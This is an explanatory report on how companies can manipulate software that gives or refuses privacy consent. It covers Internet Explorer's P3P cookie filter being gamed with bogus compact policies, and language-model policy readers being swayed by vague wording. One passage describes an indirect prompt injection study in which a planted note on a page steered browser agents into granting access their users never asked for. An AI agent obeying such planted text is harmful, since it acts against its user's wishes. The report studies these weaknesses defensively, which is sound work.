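# How Companies Can Manipulate Agents That Give or Refuse Privacy Consent for Users

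## What consent agents do and where they can be attacked

A consent agent is software that gives, refuses or limits consent to data collection for its user. The request may be a cookie banner, a privacy policy attached to a new account, or a screen for granting one application access to another. The vendor is the company that asks for consent and gains from getting it. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. The vendor writes the text and designs the page that the agent works from, so it has many chances to influence the agent's answer.

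### Notice and consent

Websites ask for permission under a model that lawyers call notice and consent, or notice and choice. A company publishes a statement of what it does with personal data, and the user agrees or declines. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, adopted the idea as part of a set of fair information principles and in the late 1990s left companies to regulate themselves. McDonald and Cranor recount in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that companies did not have to publish a policy, but the FTC could hold them to any policy they did publish.

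European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a clear affirmative act. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, explain that neither a pre-ticked box nor continuing to browse meets this standard. A separate EU directive requires opt-in consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, which is why sites show consent banners. Cookies are small files that a site stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use them to recognise the same person across sites.

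Reading the notices is close to impossible. McDonald and Cranor found that the policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours. (Their conclusion gives about 201 hours, but their own inputs produce 244.) Policies have since grown longer. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which also covers less popular sites, found that the median rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. For *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), Wagner collected more than 50,000 policy texts, mostly from popular sites. Their average length quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, by which time the typical policy was about as hard to read as the Harvard Law Review.

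The owner of a consent banner usually wants users to accept. Nouwens and colleagues examined banners on 680 UK sites and judged that 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Six years later, banners seemed better but still not good. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) crawled popular and less popular sites from the UK in May 2026. Of the 1,058 sites that showed a cookie notice, 33% offered no direct way to reject, and another 17% offered one but made it visually less prominent.

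So people have good reasons to hand the job to software. The software then meets the same long text and the same lopsided banner.

### Four kinds of consent agent

The oldest kind of consent agent is a browser or other program that compares a site's coded privacy policy with its user's stated preferences. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from the early 2000s, let sites publish their policies in this machine-readable form. Such an agent never has to interpret prose, but it relies on the code being accurate, and Wagner points out that P3P had no mechanism to ensure that the code matched the written policy or the site's behaviour.

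Browser extensions that fill in consent banners follow preset rules. Consent-O-Matic, from Aarhus University, recognises the pop-ups of common consent management platforms and completes them using preferences the user set in advance. (A consent management platform is a code library that a website installs to show the banner and pass the answer on to advertisers, on the vendor's behalf.) An extension like this doesn't read the privacy policy or assess the vendor. When a site changes its banner, someone has to rewrite the rule.

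Language models made it possible to build agents that read the policy itself. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, built one on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. It fetches a policy, splits it into sections, sorts the passages by topic, summarises them, looks for opt-outs and answers questions. In a study with 100 participants, people who used it scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension, against 1.8 for people who read the policy unaided, and they finished in 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8. The agent leaves the decision to the user. If it could give or refuse consent based on its own judgement, it would be a full consent agent, but it would still make the same reading errors.

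General browser agents are language-model systems that operate a browser to do tasks such as booking a trip or filling in a form, and they meet consent requests along the way. In the common cycle that *GapLeak* (2026) describes, the agent captures the current page as code, as a screenshot or as both, the model chooses the next action, and the agent executes it before starting again. *BrowserArena* (2025) gave several models 80 tasks involving the BBC's website, which reliably shows a privacy banner, and the models differed in how often they managed to close it. Such tasks don't include the user's views on tracking. An agent trying only to get past the banner may well click the biggest button, which lets vendors influence the choice through their button sizes.

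How an agent works is separate from who provides it. A university group that gives away an extension has no obvious stake in the user's answers, but a browser maker that also sells advertising is both agent provider and vendor. One company can also hold both roles when the agent is a policy reader. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* that Anthropic and OpenAI have introduced language-model features that help users search and understand long documents. A company that offers such a tool for its own policy supplies both the policy and the tool that interprets it. Vendor capture occurs when payment, ownership or dependence makes an agent serve vendors at its user's expense. Having one company in both roles creates an opportunity for capture but doesn't prove that it has happened.

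### A simple model of the decision

An agent that judges a request needs some standard of what is acceptable. Researchers often propose contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It judges a flow of data by whether it fits the norms of the setting, and describes each flow by five elements: the type of data, the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the data are about) and the conditions under which the data move. A doctor who sends a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment respects the norms of medicine. If the doctor sells the diagnosis to an advertiser, the flow violates those norms because the recipient and the conditions have changed, even though the data type, sender and subject are the same. A consent agent that uses the theory tries to identify the five elements from the privacy policy.

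The whole decision then fits in a few lines. The agent reads the vendor's text and forms an estimate *p* of the vendor's actual practices. It holds a user profile *u*, the stored preferences from which it decides. From the two it computes a risk score *R(p, u)* and compares the score with two thresholds, a lower one *a* and an upper one *b*:

- if *R* is below *a*, it accepts;
- if *R* is above *b*, it refuses;
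- if *R* lies between them, or if the agent has little confidence in *p*, it escalates, meaning that it hands the decision back to the user.

Finally, the agent carries out the decision on the page. Real agents skip some of these steps. A rule-based extension goes straight from the profile to the click, and a browser agent may never compute anything like *R* during a shopping task.

Suppose risk runs from 0 to 10, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, and a policy contains the sentence "We may share certain information with partners to improve our services." If the agent takes "partners" to mean the firm that hosts the website, it scores the request at 2 and accepts, but if it takes the word to mean advertising brokers, it scores the request at 8 and refuses. The sentence supports both readings, so a well-calibrated agent would escalate because it can't determine who the recipient is.

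### Five points of attack

Wording can shift the agent's estimate *p*. In the example above, the vendor did not lie, and a slightly more reassuring phrase might have been enough to make the agent choose the harmless reading. Vague wording, which leaves room for this, is common in policies. Tao and colleagues found that in 2025 about 75% of sentences in AI companies' policies contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". The figure for software policies in general was 72% in 2021.

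An agent can also make the right decision and fail to carry it out, because page design can affect what it clicks. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) found banners where refusing takes more clicks than accepting, or where the way to refuse is missing or harder to see, at rates of 57% among globally popular sites, 61% in their EU sample and 63% in their US sample, although the US crawl yielded only 84 banners. Deceptive defaults, which are options that harm the user and stay on unless someone changes them, can cause the same failure. Nouwens and colleagues cite an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which preselecting the options raised acceptance among human visitors from 0.16% to 83.55%. An agent that opens the settings panel and presses "save" without checking the switches would also accept the preselected options.

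Injected instructions bypass the estimates and scores that a consent agent would otherwise use to decide. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested browser agents in a simulated workspace where a short note on a page steered them towards granting access that their user had never mentioned. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, either approving an access request or registering an outside address to receive account data. The setting was artificial and the attacker was a third party, but a vendor could place a similar note in its own policy, where few people would see it.

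An agent provider that earns income from vendors could adjust the scoring or the thresholds in their favor. It could raise *a* from 3 to 5, or count advertising partners as low risk by default. Each policy summary would remain accurate, so the user would find no mistake, only a few more acceptances. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026), which proposes an agent that automates routine consent choices, lists adversarial policies and capture by vendor incentives as manipulation risks that call for guardrails.

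Finally, a site can track the visitor even after the agent correctly refuses consent. A 2023 study of 97,000 EU websites by Bouhoula and colleagues, cited by Clarke and Mehrnezhad, found that 65.4% of sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after an explicit refusal. Singh and colleagues, who crawled sites during 2025, also observed third-party cookies after opt-out, with advertising trackers the most common. Reading the banner more accurately would not help. The agent would have to monitor what the site does after the refusal or block the cookies itself.

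Different kinds of agent are vulnerable to different attacks. A rule-based extension ignores prose, so vague wording or hidden instructions in a policy cannot affect it, but a redesigned banner can suddenly stop it from working. Agents built on language models cope better with unfamiliar pages, but the same flexibility lets text on the page redirect them.

### When the attacker wrote the document

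The likely attacker of a consent agent is the company whose site or privacy policy the agent is reading. In the threat model of Singh and colleagues, the adversary is the website operator or its consent management platform, with full control over the page, the banner's logic and the cookies. Prompt injection researchers usually assume an outside attacker. Hossen's attacker, for example, is anyone who can post to a shared document, a support ticket or a review page that the agent will later read. The service's owner is not involved in that attack, so a defence can treat the planted text as foreign. A consent agent can't protect itself by discarding a policy author's text as untrusted, because that text is its main evidence about what the vendor does.

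Intent is also very hard to infer from a policy's text. An adversarial privacy policy is one that a vendor has written or served so that an automated reader reaches a decision the user would not have wanted. Many policies could have that effect unintentionally. Tao and colleagues suggest several innocent causes of vagueness in AI companies' policies: the models' behaviour is hard to describe precisely, one policy has to comply with the laws of many countries, and products change faster than lawyers can redraft. They also found signs that companies copy and adapt each other's clauses, so a company may publish a misleading sentence without having thought hard about it. According to *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), even experts in law and policy struggle to agree on what policies mean.

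Consent agents also misread policies when nobody is attacking them. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort passages from a standard set of policies, it identified only 16% of the passages about how long companies keep data and 43% of those about users' choices. Newer models presumably do better, but an agent that misses a retention clause will wrongly accept the policy whether the vendor buried the clause or the model overlooked it. Mismatches between policy and practice are just as ambiguous. Wagner cites one study in which 14% of mobile app policies contained misleading statements and another in which 40% of apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. Some of those developers were surely deceiving people, but others had probably pasted in a template and forgotten about it.

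A wrong acceptance is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. Text that only software can see, or a milder version of the policy served only to agents, would be much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for either. A vendor trying to avoid detection would use neither. It would probably also avoid lying, at least in the United States, where the FTC can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Vague but defensible language carries less legal risk than a lie and resembles the wording of other companies' policies.

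## How websites got cookies past Internet Explorer's privacy filter

Internet Explorer 6, which Microsoft released in August 2001, was probably the first consent agent with a mass audience. It accepted, restricted or blocked each cookie based on a short code that the website sent with it. Over the next decade, thousands of websites sent codes that got their cookies accepted but did not describe what the sites did with data. This was probably also the first time vendors gamed a consent agent on a large scale. The practice is unusually well documented because anyone could collect and count the codes.

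### Compact policies and the default setting

The codes belonged to P3P, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, began in 1997 and published in 2002. Its designers first wanted browsers to negotiate with websites over privacy. They dropped that idea before release, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Comments on Federal Trade Commission Preliminary Staff Report* (2011). The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, who had chaired the P3P working group and later documented its failure, wrote those comments. (Global Privacy Control, a later signal, reverses P3P's direction: the browser announces the user's choice to the site.)

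A site could declare its practices in two forms. The full policy was a structured file covering everything the site did with personal data. The compact policy summarised only the site's cookie practices, in a string of three- or four-character codes called tokens, which the server sent with the cookie. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues explain in *P3P Deployment on Websites* (2007) that the compact policy let a browser decide quickly how to handle a cookie, and that every site using one also had to maintain a full policy.

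The token ONL, for instance, means the site collects email addresses or other online contact details, and CON means it contacts people for marketing. A small letter after some tokens shows whether the user has a choice, so CONi stands for marketing with opt-in, CONo for marketing with opt-out, and plain CON for marketing with no choice. A valid compact policy needed at least one token on each of five subjects: the categories of data, the purpose, the recipients, how long the site keeps the data, and whether users can see data about themselves. A site that collected no identifying data could send the token NID and skip the rest.

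Internet Explorer had six privacy levels, with medium as the default. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes how this setting handled third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the user is visiting, such as an advertising network. The browser blocked any third-party cookie that had no compact policy or one that Microsoft classed as unsatisfactory. If the visited site itself sent a cookie with an unsatisfactory policy, the browser kept it only until the end of the session.

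Microsoft (2001) called a cookie unsatisfactory if its compact policy said the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without giving users a choice. A policy containing ONL and CON would fail under this definition, but changing CON to CONo would let it pass. Few users changed the privacy setting, so the medium default applied to nearly everyone.

The filter gave companies a strong reason to adopt P3P, and about a third of the most popular websites eventually did. Cranor told the FTC that one group of adopters wanted to be seen as privacy leaders, but most of the others were trying to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies.

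### Why an empty policy passed

Internet Explorer's filter used a list of forbidden combinations of tokens. The browser blocked a third-party cookie if the site sent no compact policy, or if the tokens it recognised in the policy included every token of a forbidden combination. Removing a token could never complete a combination, so declaring fewer tokens could only improve a cookie's chances of getting through. A compact policy with no recognised tokens matched nothing on the list, so the browser accepted the cookie.

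Leon and colleagues found that Internet Explorer ignored tokens that the standard didn't define. It also didn't check whether required tokens were missing or whether tokens contradicted each other.

The P3P standard was partly responsible. It instructed browsers to ignore unknown tokens in a policy so that the vocabulary could grow later, as Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* pointed out. Sites also listed only what they did, so a missing token implied that the site did not do that thing. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they made browsers treat a string of gibberish as a declaration that the site collected no data for any purpose.

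In the risk model from the previous section, missing tokens should have lowered the agent's confidence in its estimate *p*. Internet Explorer instead treated the site as having no privacy problems. Its designers had seen that missing information could be a warning sign, since the browser blocked third-party cookies that came with no policy at all, but a site could avoid this block with a policy of one meaningless word.

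Users had little chance of noticing. Internet Explorer 6 did not check the full policy when deciding how to handle a cookie. Later versions also didn't tell users when a full policy was missing, according to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*. The browser showed a small icon when the filter blocked something, so users saw no sign of a site that evaded the filter.

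Four strings that Leon and colleagues discuss show how little a site had to send:

| Compact policy | Who used or recommended it | What the tokens mean | Why the filter let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAO PSA OUR | Microsoft's support site recommended it | Users can see their contact details and some other data; the site does research under an ID code; only the site's own helpers receive data | No token for the category of data, so no identifiable data to object to |
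| AMZN | Amazon, 2010 | Nothing | The browser ignored the unknown token, leaving an empty policy |
| HONK | Facebook, 2009 | Nothing | The same |
| DSP LAW | Facebook, 2010 | The site has a way to resolve disputes; a law may determine the remedies | Both tokens are real, but neither concerns the collection or use of data |

A careful reader would have been suspicious of CAO PSA OUR. CAO means that users can see their contact details, so the site presumably holds them. The filter missed this because it examined only categories, purposes and recipients, and CAO is a token about access. Facebook's DSP LAW passed for a similar reason. The company's written privacy policy described cookies that it used for advertising and stored for an extended period, but neither token covered this.

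### A disclaimer in code

Within months of the browser's release, Benjamin Wright, a lawyer who specialised in electronic commerce, was selling advice on how to get past the filter without making privacy promises. He argued that P3P was dangerous for companies because a court could enforce a coded privacy policy like a contract. He pointed to US Bancorp, which had paid $7.5 million after lawsuits over misstatements in its privacy policy. His website advised administrators to add a dummy token that disavowed whatever the other tokens promised, and offered a 30-page monograph on the subject for $49.95.

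Cranor (2001) replied on a W3C mailing list that the scheme clearly violated the standard. Unknown tokens do not change the meaning of a compact policy, so a site that adds one is still making a statement about its practices, even if it "crosses its fingers behind its back". She added that many people expected the FTC to consider the trick deceptive. The following month, Wright wrote to another W3C list recommending that organisations state their privacy terms in plain English, and Cranor (2002) posted the same reply.

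Cranor's argument works well against Wright's scheme, because under the rule on unknown tokens the browser deletes the disclaimer and keeps the promises. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a representation by the site. But the rule is much less help against AMZN or HONK, because once the browser deletes the only token, no express promise remains. A regulator would then have to argue that an empty policy is misleading because browsers treat it as a declaration of good behaviour.

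### How common the errors were

Leon and colleagues measured the problem in August 2010. Their crawler visited 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the cache of a privacy-focused search engine, and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Scripts checked the policies for undefined tokens, missing tokens and contradictions, and found at least one error at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Of the 100 most-visited websites, 48 sent compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Another script applied Internet Explorer's default rule to each policy, and about 98% of the faulty ones passed.

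All but 118 of the 21,963 policies without errors would also have passed the browser's filter. It seems more likely that sites avoided declaring practices the filter would block than that almost all of them treated their visitors' data well.

The 34% error rate counts each website separately, but websites on the same domain often send the same policy. Six domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and Tripod, a web host, had 2,575 of them. Counted by domain, the error rate falls to 24%. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound because their scripts could not detect when a well-formed policy was untrue.

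TRUSTe sold privacy seals certifying websites' privacy practices, but the sites it certified had errors in their compact policies as often as the whole sample did. Of the 391 certified sites with compact policies, 134 (34%) had errors. According to Cranor's comments to the FTC, TRUSTe then acknowledged that it did not routinely review P3P compliance and did not expect to start.

### Typing errors, copied codes and evasion

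Many of the errors look like honest mistakes. Administrators wrote OPT for OTP and TIA for TAI, ran tokens together without spaces, or used CUS, which existed only in early drafts of the standard. The most common mistake was adding an "a" to CUR, a token that takes no added letter. The extra letter did not change the meaning, so the researchers excluded the 5,295 sites with only this mistake from their error count.

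A high error rate alone is weak evidence of cheating. Internet Explorer ignored full policies when deciding about cookies, so sites had little to gain from garbling them, yet an earlier study that Leon and colleagues cite found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies.

AMZN and HONK are much harder to explain as mistakes. Neither resembles a real token, and Internet Explorer would have blocked the companies' third-party cookies if they had sent no compact policy. The lack of full policies also points to evasion. Leon and colleagues found that 27% of error-free compact policies came with full policies, compared with fewer than 7% of those with undefined tokens. Some other kinds of error showed the opposite pattern. Of the sites that claimed to make decisions about individuals without declaring any data that could identify them, 40% had full policies. The researchers suspect that many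 of these sites' operators were trying to comply but misunderstood the tokens.

A large share of the faulty policies were copied, some of them from Microsoft. Internet Explorer could treat a page inside a frame as a third party even when it came from the same server, so visitors lost their session data. Microsoft's support site recommended the policy CAO PSA OUR as a workaround. It appeared 2,756 times in the data, making up nearly a quarter of all faulty policies. Of the sites that used it, only 31 had a full policy and none was among the 100 most visited. Microsoft removed the support page shortly after the study appeared.

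An administrator who pasted in that string may only have wanted a shopping basket to work. In *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Carson how this happened. A webmaster noticed that cookies had stopped arriving, assumed the fault was technical and swapped in code that worked, without fully realising that he had written a new privacy policy for the company.

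A post on the O'Reilly technology blog was more open about its purpose, offering a longer string, NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM, that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". Leon and colleagues found it at 4,360 sites, 12 of which had full policies. Their scripts could detect no error in the string, so it does not count towards the 11,176. They examined 30 of these sites by hand and could find no readable privacy policy at half of them. None of the policies at the other half properly matched the tokens. NOI, for example, means that the site keeps no information identified with the user.

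One popular question-and-answer site told administrators that their codes had to be true, and printed a warning under its example. That example never appeared in the data. The researchers attribute its absence to the warning, but it may also be that few people read the example.

They conclude that most of the errors came from people who wanted to get past the filter and did not consider whether the codes were accurate. This explanation fits the evidence better than mass incompetence or mass fraud. The motive made no difference to users, because a cookie with a carelessly copied policy tracks them just as effectively as one with a dishonest policy.

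### Microsoft, Google and the claim that P3P was dead

After the study, Facebook replaced DSP LAW with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, and a link to an explanation. Google used the same method. In February 2012, Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings with a header that began "This is not a P3P policy!" A person would read that as a refusal to declare anything, but Internet Explorer treated the words as unknown tokens, ignored them and accepted the cookie.

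Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012) noted that Microsoft's accusation came days after reports that Google had bypassed cookie blocking in Apple's Safari. The UK's data protection regulator asked Google for an explanation, according to Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies*.

Whetstone, Google's head of communications, replied the same day in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*. She argued that P3P dated from 2002 and was "widely non-operational", and that newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" button or signing in to other sites with a Google account, could not work under it. She wrote that Google had been open about its approach and that its header linked to an explanation. She also used the 2010 study to criticize Microsoft, whose live.com and msn.com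 sites had sent faulty policies and whose support page had spread one.

Much of this was fair. P3P was a clumsy language, and Cranor herself told Carson that a company that built profiles only from non-identifying data had basically no way to say so. Cranor had also already alerted Microsoft to the loophole in 2010, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft accuses Google of circumventing IE privacy policies*, and Whetstone quoted a privacy researcher's complaint that Microsoft had done nothing about it until Google was involved. In *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls*, Cubrilovic (2012) observed that Microsoft had not mentioned Facebook, in which it owned shares, and estimated that almost 500 of the 10,000 most popular sites were sending invalid headers.

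But the standard's age does not explain why a company would send the header, since a company that considered P3P obsolete could have left it out. By 2012 Internet Explorer was the only mainstream browser that acted on compact policies, and it would have blocked the company's third-party cookies without one. The note to human readers also disclosed little, because people could see it only by inspecting the technical headers with special tools. Under P3P's rules, a site whose practices did not fit the vocabulary was supposed to choose the closest terms, explain the rest in its written policy, and avoid misleading anyone.

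Google may also not always have found a valid policy impractical. Leon and colleagues had listed google.com among the sites without detectable errors in August 2010. Either Google had changed its policy since then, or different Google servers sent different policies.

American courts did little to settle whether a bogus compact policy is itself deceptive. In *Del Vecchio v. Amazon*, users sued in 2011 over Amazon's handling of the browser's filter, and a federal judge dismissed their first complaint that December because they had not plausibly alleged harm. In the litigation over Facebook's tracking of users across the web, the plaintiffs' lawyers attached the study by Leon and colleagues to their December 2015 complaint. Facebook agreed in 2022 to settle that case for $90 million, which left the question open. Leon and colleagues thought the FTC had the authority to act against false machine-readable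 policies, but it had not done so when they wrote.

### Would rejecting malformed policies have worked?

Leon and colleagues proposed that Internet Explorer run the same checks as their scripts and treat faulty policies as unsatisfactory, which would give companies a reason to fix their codes. They warned that sites might then switch to errors that automated analysis cannot easily find.

The study's data suggest that many sites had already moved to policies that the proposed checks would not catch. The O'Reilly string would have passed all of the checks, and it made up a fifth of the policies that the study counted as free of errors. The scripts flagged the video site Hulu's policy only because of a misspelt token, OPTa where it presumably meant OTPa. With the spelling corrected, the policy would have passed, even though it contained NID, the token for collecting no identifying information.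 Hulu's written policy said the company might use cookies to link viewing to personally identifiable information.

Amazon's response to the study is also consistent with the warning. It replaced AMZN with a compact policy that appeared valid. The full policy behind it was invalid, and stated that the compact policy covered "some, but not all" of Amazon's practices. Cranor conceded that Amazon was no longer evading the filter if the new tokens matched what it did with cookies, but a syntax check could not establish whether they matched.

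Microsoft eventually added a partial fix. Its *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes an option in Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any compact policy with an undefined token. On a test page with six third-party cookies, the default setting blocked the two without a policy and accepted the other four, two with valid tokens and two with nonsense tokens. With the option on, the browser also blocked the two with nonsense tokens.

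This rule would have stopped AMZN, HONK and Google's English sentence. As Microsoft describes it, it would not have stopped CAO PSA OUR or DSP LAW, because every token in those strings is real. Only about a third of the faulty policies in the 2010 data contained undefined tokens. Read literally, the rule would also have rejected the 5,295 policies whose only fault was the harmless extra letter in CURa. Even microsoft.com's policy, which Microsoft had printed in 2012 as an example of how P3P should look, contained CUSo, a token that Leon and colleagues had marked as invalid.

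Strict checking still has an advantage, because a vendor that has to replace gibberish with a false statement becomes easier to prosecute. A company that sends NID, unlike one that sends AMZN, has made a specific claim that an investigator can compare with its practices. That helps users only if somebody prosecutes. Cranor told the FTC that enforcement would be critical, because any machine-readable format that browsers acted on would tempt companies to misrepresent their policies. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the check for missing tokens, which Microsoft did not describe as part of its option. The policies CAO PSA OUR and DSP LAW worked only because the browser treated missing tokens as favourable.

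No one knows whether strict checking would have made vendors more honest, because Microsoft left the option off by default, behind a checkbox in the advanced settings. Too few people were likely to find the checkbox for any vendor to care. Microsoft then removed P3P support from both of its browsers in Windows 10.

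## Vague and selective wording in policies read by language models

Internet Explorer compared a site's privacy codes with a fixed list, and a site could pass the check by leaving codes out. Agents built on language models read the written policy instead, which gives a vendor many more ways to present the same practice. Without lying or giving the model instructions, the vendor can choose a milder word, add a qualification, move a clause to another document or surround it with reassurance.

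### How two policy readers work

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that rates the privacy policy of each site its user visits. PRISMe downloads the policy as plain text and sends all of it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It prompts the model to act as a data protection expert on an ethics council. The model picks criteria to suit the policy, looks for ethical problems, rates the policy from 1 to 5 on each criterion and checks its own work, all in at most 600 words. PRISMe then averages the ratings and shows a green smiley if the average is above 3, a yellow one if it is 2.5 to 3, and a red one if it is lower. Users can also look at the separate ratings or ask questions in a chat.

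The researchers set the colour boundaries by hand, using ten sites with good grades and ten with bad grades from ToS;DR, a project that crowdsources reviews of online terms. They compared a sample of ratings with the policies themselves and asked an ethicist and a lawyer to look at some examples. These checks suggest that the ratings are sensible, but they don't provide an error rate. The 20 sites can't be used to test the boundaries because they were used to set them, and the researchers acknowledge that no policy has an agreed correct score.

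In a study with 22 participants who rarely or never read privacy policies, PRISMe gave 368 chat answers. The researchers found 12 that left out relevant information, 12 that repeated the policy's flattering language, eight that were too generic to be useful, and five that contained made-up claims. One of the five included the claim that outside auditors checked how PayPal anonymises data, which the policy did not specify.

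The agent built by Sun and colleagues summarises policies instead of rating them. When GPT-4o-mini sorted passages into the agent's ten topics, about 90% of its labels were correct, but it found only 53% of the passages that belonged to each topic. An older statistical classifier found 65%, but only 53% of its labels were correct. Even for third-party sharing, which is probably what most users worry about, GPT-4o-mini missed 31% of the passages.

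Some of these misses may be due to the prompt, which requires the model to assign exactly one topic to each passage. If a paragraph about data collection ends with a statement that the company keeps the data indefinitely, the model has to leave out one of the two topics. This may partly explain why it found so few passages about retention.

The user study would not have revealed this problem because its comprehension test had no question on retention. The three multiple-choice questions covered the types of data collected, data sharing and users' rights. Participants who used the agent rated their trust in the information at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who read the policy themselves, even though the agent's summary could easily have missed something.

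### Wording that misleads without giving instructions

Euphemism replaces an informative word with a pleasant one. "Trusted partners", for example, gives the vendor's opinion of the recipients but does not identify them. When a participant asked PRISMe where TikTok would send their data, the answer ended with "mainly shared within TikTok and with trusted partners". In another exchange, a participant asked who a company's trusted partners were. The policy didn't define the term, and the model made up an answer.

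A vendor using reassuring framing discloses a practice but surrounds it with comforting remarks, which a model may repeat in its summary. Sun and colleagues print a sample answer about the film database IMDb that lists six kinds of sharing, including giving information to advertising companies, and concludes that sharing is "done in a controlled manner with specific purposes and limitations". The model could have added this line even if nothing in IMDb's policy suggested it, since language models often end on a positive note. Either way, the user reads a favourable judgement that the list doesn't support.

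A clause with "may" can hide how often something happens. "We may share your data with advertisers" is true of a company that does so every day and of one that has never done so but wants to keep the option. A model cannot find the frequency in the text, so it has to guess, repeat the word "may", or say that the policy doesn't give it.

Omissions are harder to detect, especially when the language model chooses its own criteria. If a policy doesn't mention data retention, GPT-4o may not create a criterion for it, and then the omission won't affect PRISMe's average score. Checking policies against a fixed list of topics would at least reveal the omission, much as checking for missing codes would have in P3P.

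A vendor can also split its terms across linked documents. PRISMe rates only the page it retrieves, so advertising terms in a separate cookie notice would not affect the rating. PRISMe also loses the links when it converts the page to plain text. In one case, the chat could not provide the link to a data request form, even though the policy contained it. Many companies publish separate cookie notices for ordinary reasons, so splitting is weak evidence of manipulation.

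The same weakness appears when a page loads only partly. PRISMe shows a grey question mark if it retrieves fewer than 200 words. Four policies in the study loaded incompletely but exceeded this minimum, so PRISMe rated them without warning that text was missing.

A company can still bury a clause in a long policy, because a language model can read the whole policy but may not have room to report every risk. The longest policy in the PRISMe study, PayPal's, had 41,249 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and GPT-4o can take in 128,000. But PRISMe's assessment has to fit in 600 words however long the policy is. Sun and colleagues tested summarisation by asking for a fixed number of the riskiest sentences, either six or 29. If a policy has seven equally risky sentences and the model may pick only six, it has to leave one out. A vendor could exploit this by including several alarming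 but routine clauses, such as one on disclosure to the police, so that the model picks those instead of the clause the vendor wants left out.

### Does wording change the rating?

In *Assessing Privacy Policies with AI*, Aydin, Diebel-Fischer and colleagues (2024) warned that companies could get better ratings by rewording their policies, without changing what the policies mean or what the companies do. They added that a reluctant company might use phrases that are rare in a model's training data to provoke hallucinations. They called for adversarial testing but did none. Freiberger and colleagues also worried that persuasive language could inflate PRISMe's rating, but they studied the effects of such language only in the chat.

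Researchers could test the effect of wording directly and with few resources. They could describe the same data practices in several policies (one plain, one vague, one long, one reassuring, and one full of legal authority) and have the same model rate each version many times, because its output varies between runs. If the average rating differed between versions by more than this variation, the wording would be the cause. Neither of the two teams that built policy readers ran such a test.

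A published rating of Amazon's privacy policy suggests how wording could matter. Aydin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the policy with a prompt similar to PRISMe's. The model gave it 2 out of 5 for the amount of data collected, 3 each for data use and sharing with third parties, and 4 each for transparency, security, user control and children's privacy. The seven ratings average 3.43, which would be a green smiley under PRISMe's boundaries, but those for collection, use and sharing average 2.67, which would be yellow.

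An unweighted average lets clear writing and good security make up for heavy data collection. The model based its transparency rating partly on the policy's clarity and structure, so a rewrite alone could raise that rating. An increase from 4 to 5 would add only 0.14 to the overall average, but that could be enough to move a policy across a nearby boundary. Several PRISMe participants complained that the tool did not weight criteria by importance.

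Freiberger and colleagues tested a way to stop the chat from repeating flattering language. They added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the policy for relevant passages and the model answers only from those. They replayed the 339 questions that did not depend on earlier conversation. Answers with invented information fell from five to none, flattering answers from 12 to none, and answers with omissions from 12 to five. Of the 196 answers the new system gave, 185 were correct and faithful to the policy.

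But it declined to answer the other 143 questions. The researchers judged that 45 of these asked for information outside the policy and that the policy was vague or only implicit about another 42, so it was reasonable not to answer those. Another 13 were about policies that had only partly loaded. In the remaining 43, the search missed the relevant passage or the question required an overview of the whole policy. The search returned at most four passages, so a company could still hide part of its list of recipients by scattering the list over six. The fix also covers only the chat. A model that reads the entire policy, including any flattery in it, still produces the smiley, which a user in a hurry is most likely to rely on.

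The PRISMe team links the euphemism problem to broader doubts about using language models as judges. It cites one study of judgement biases in people and models, and another of universal adversarial attacks, in which the same added text changes a model's scores for many different documents. These studies make it plausible that a vendor could raise a privacy rating, but they do not show how much ordinary legal wording would raise it.

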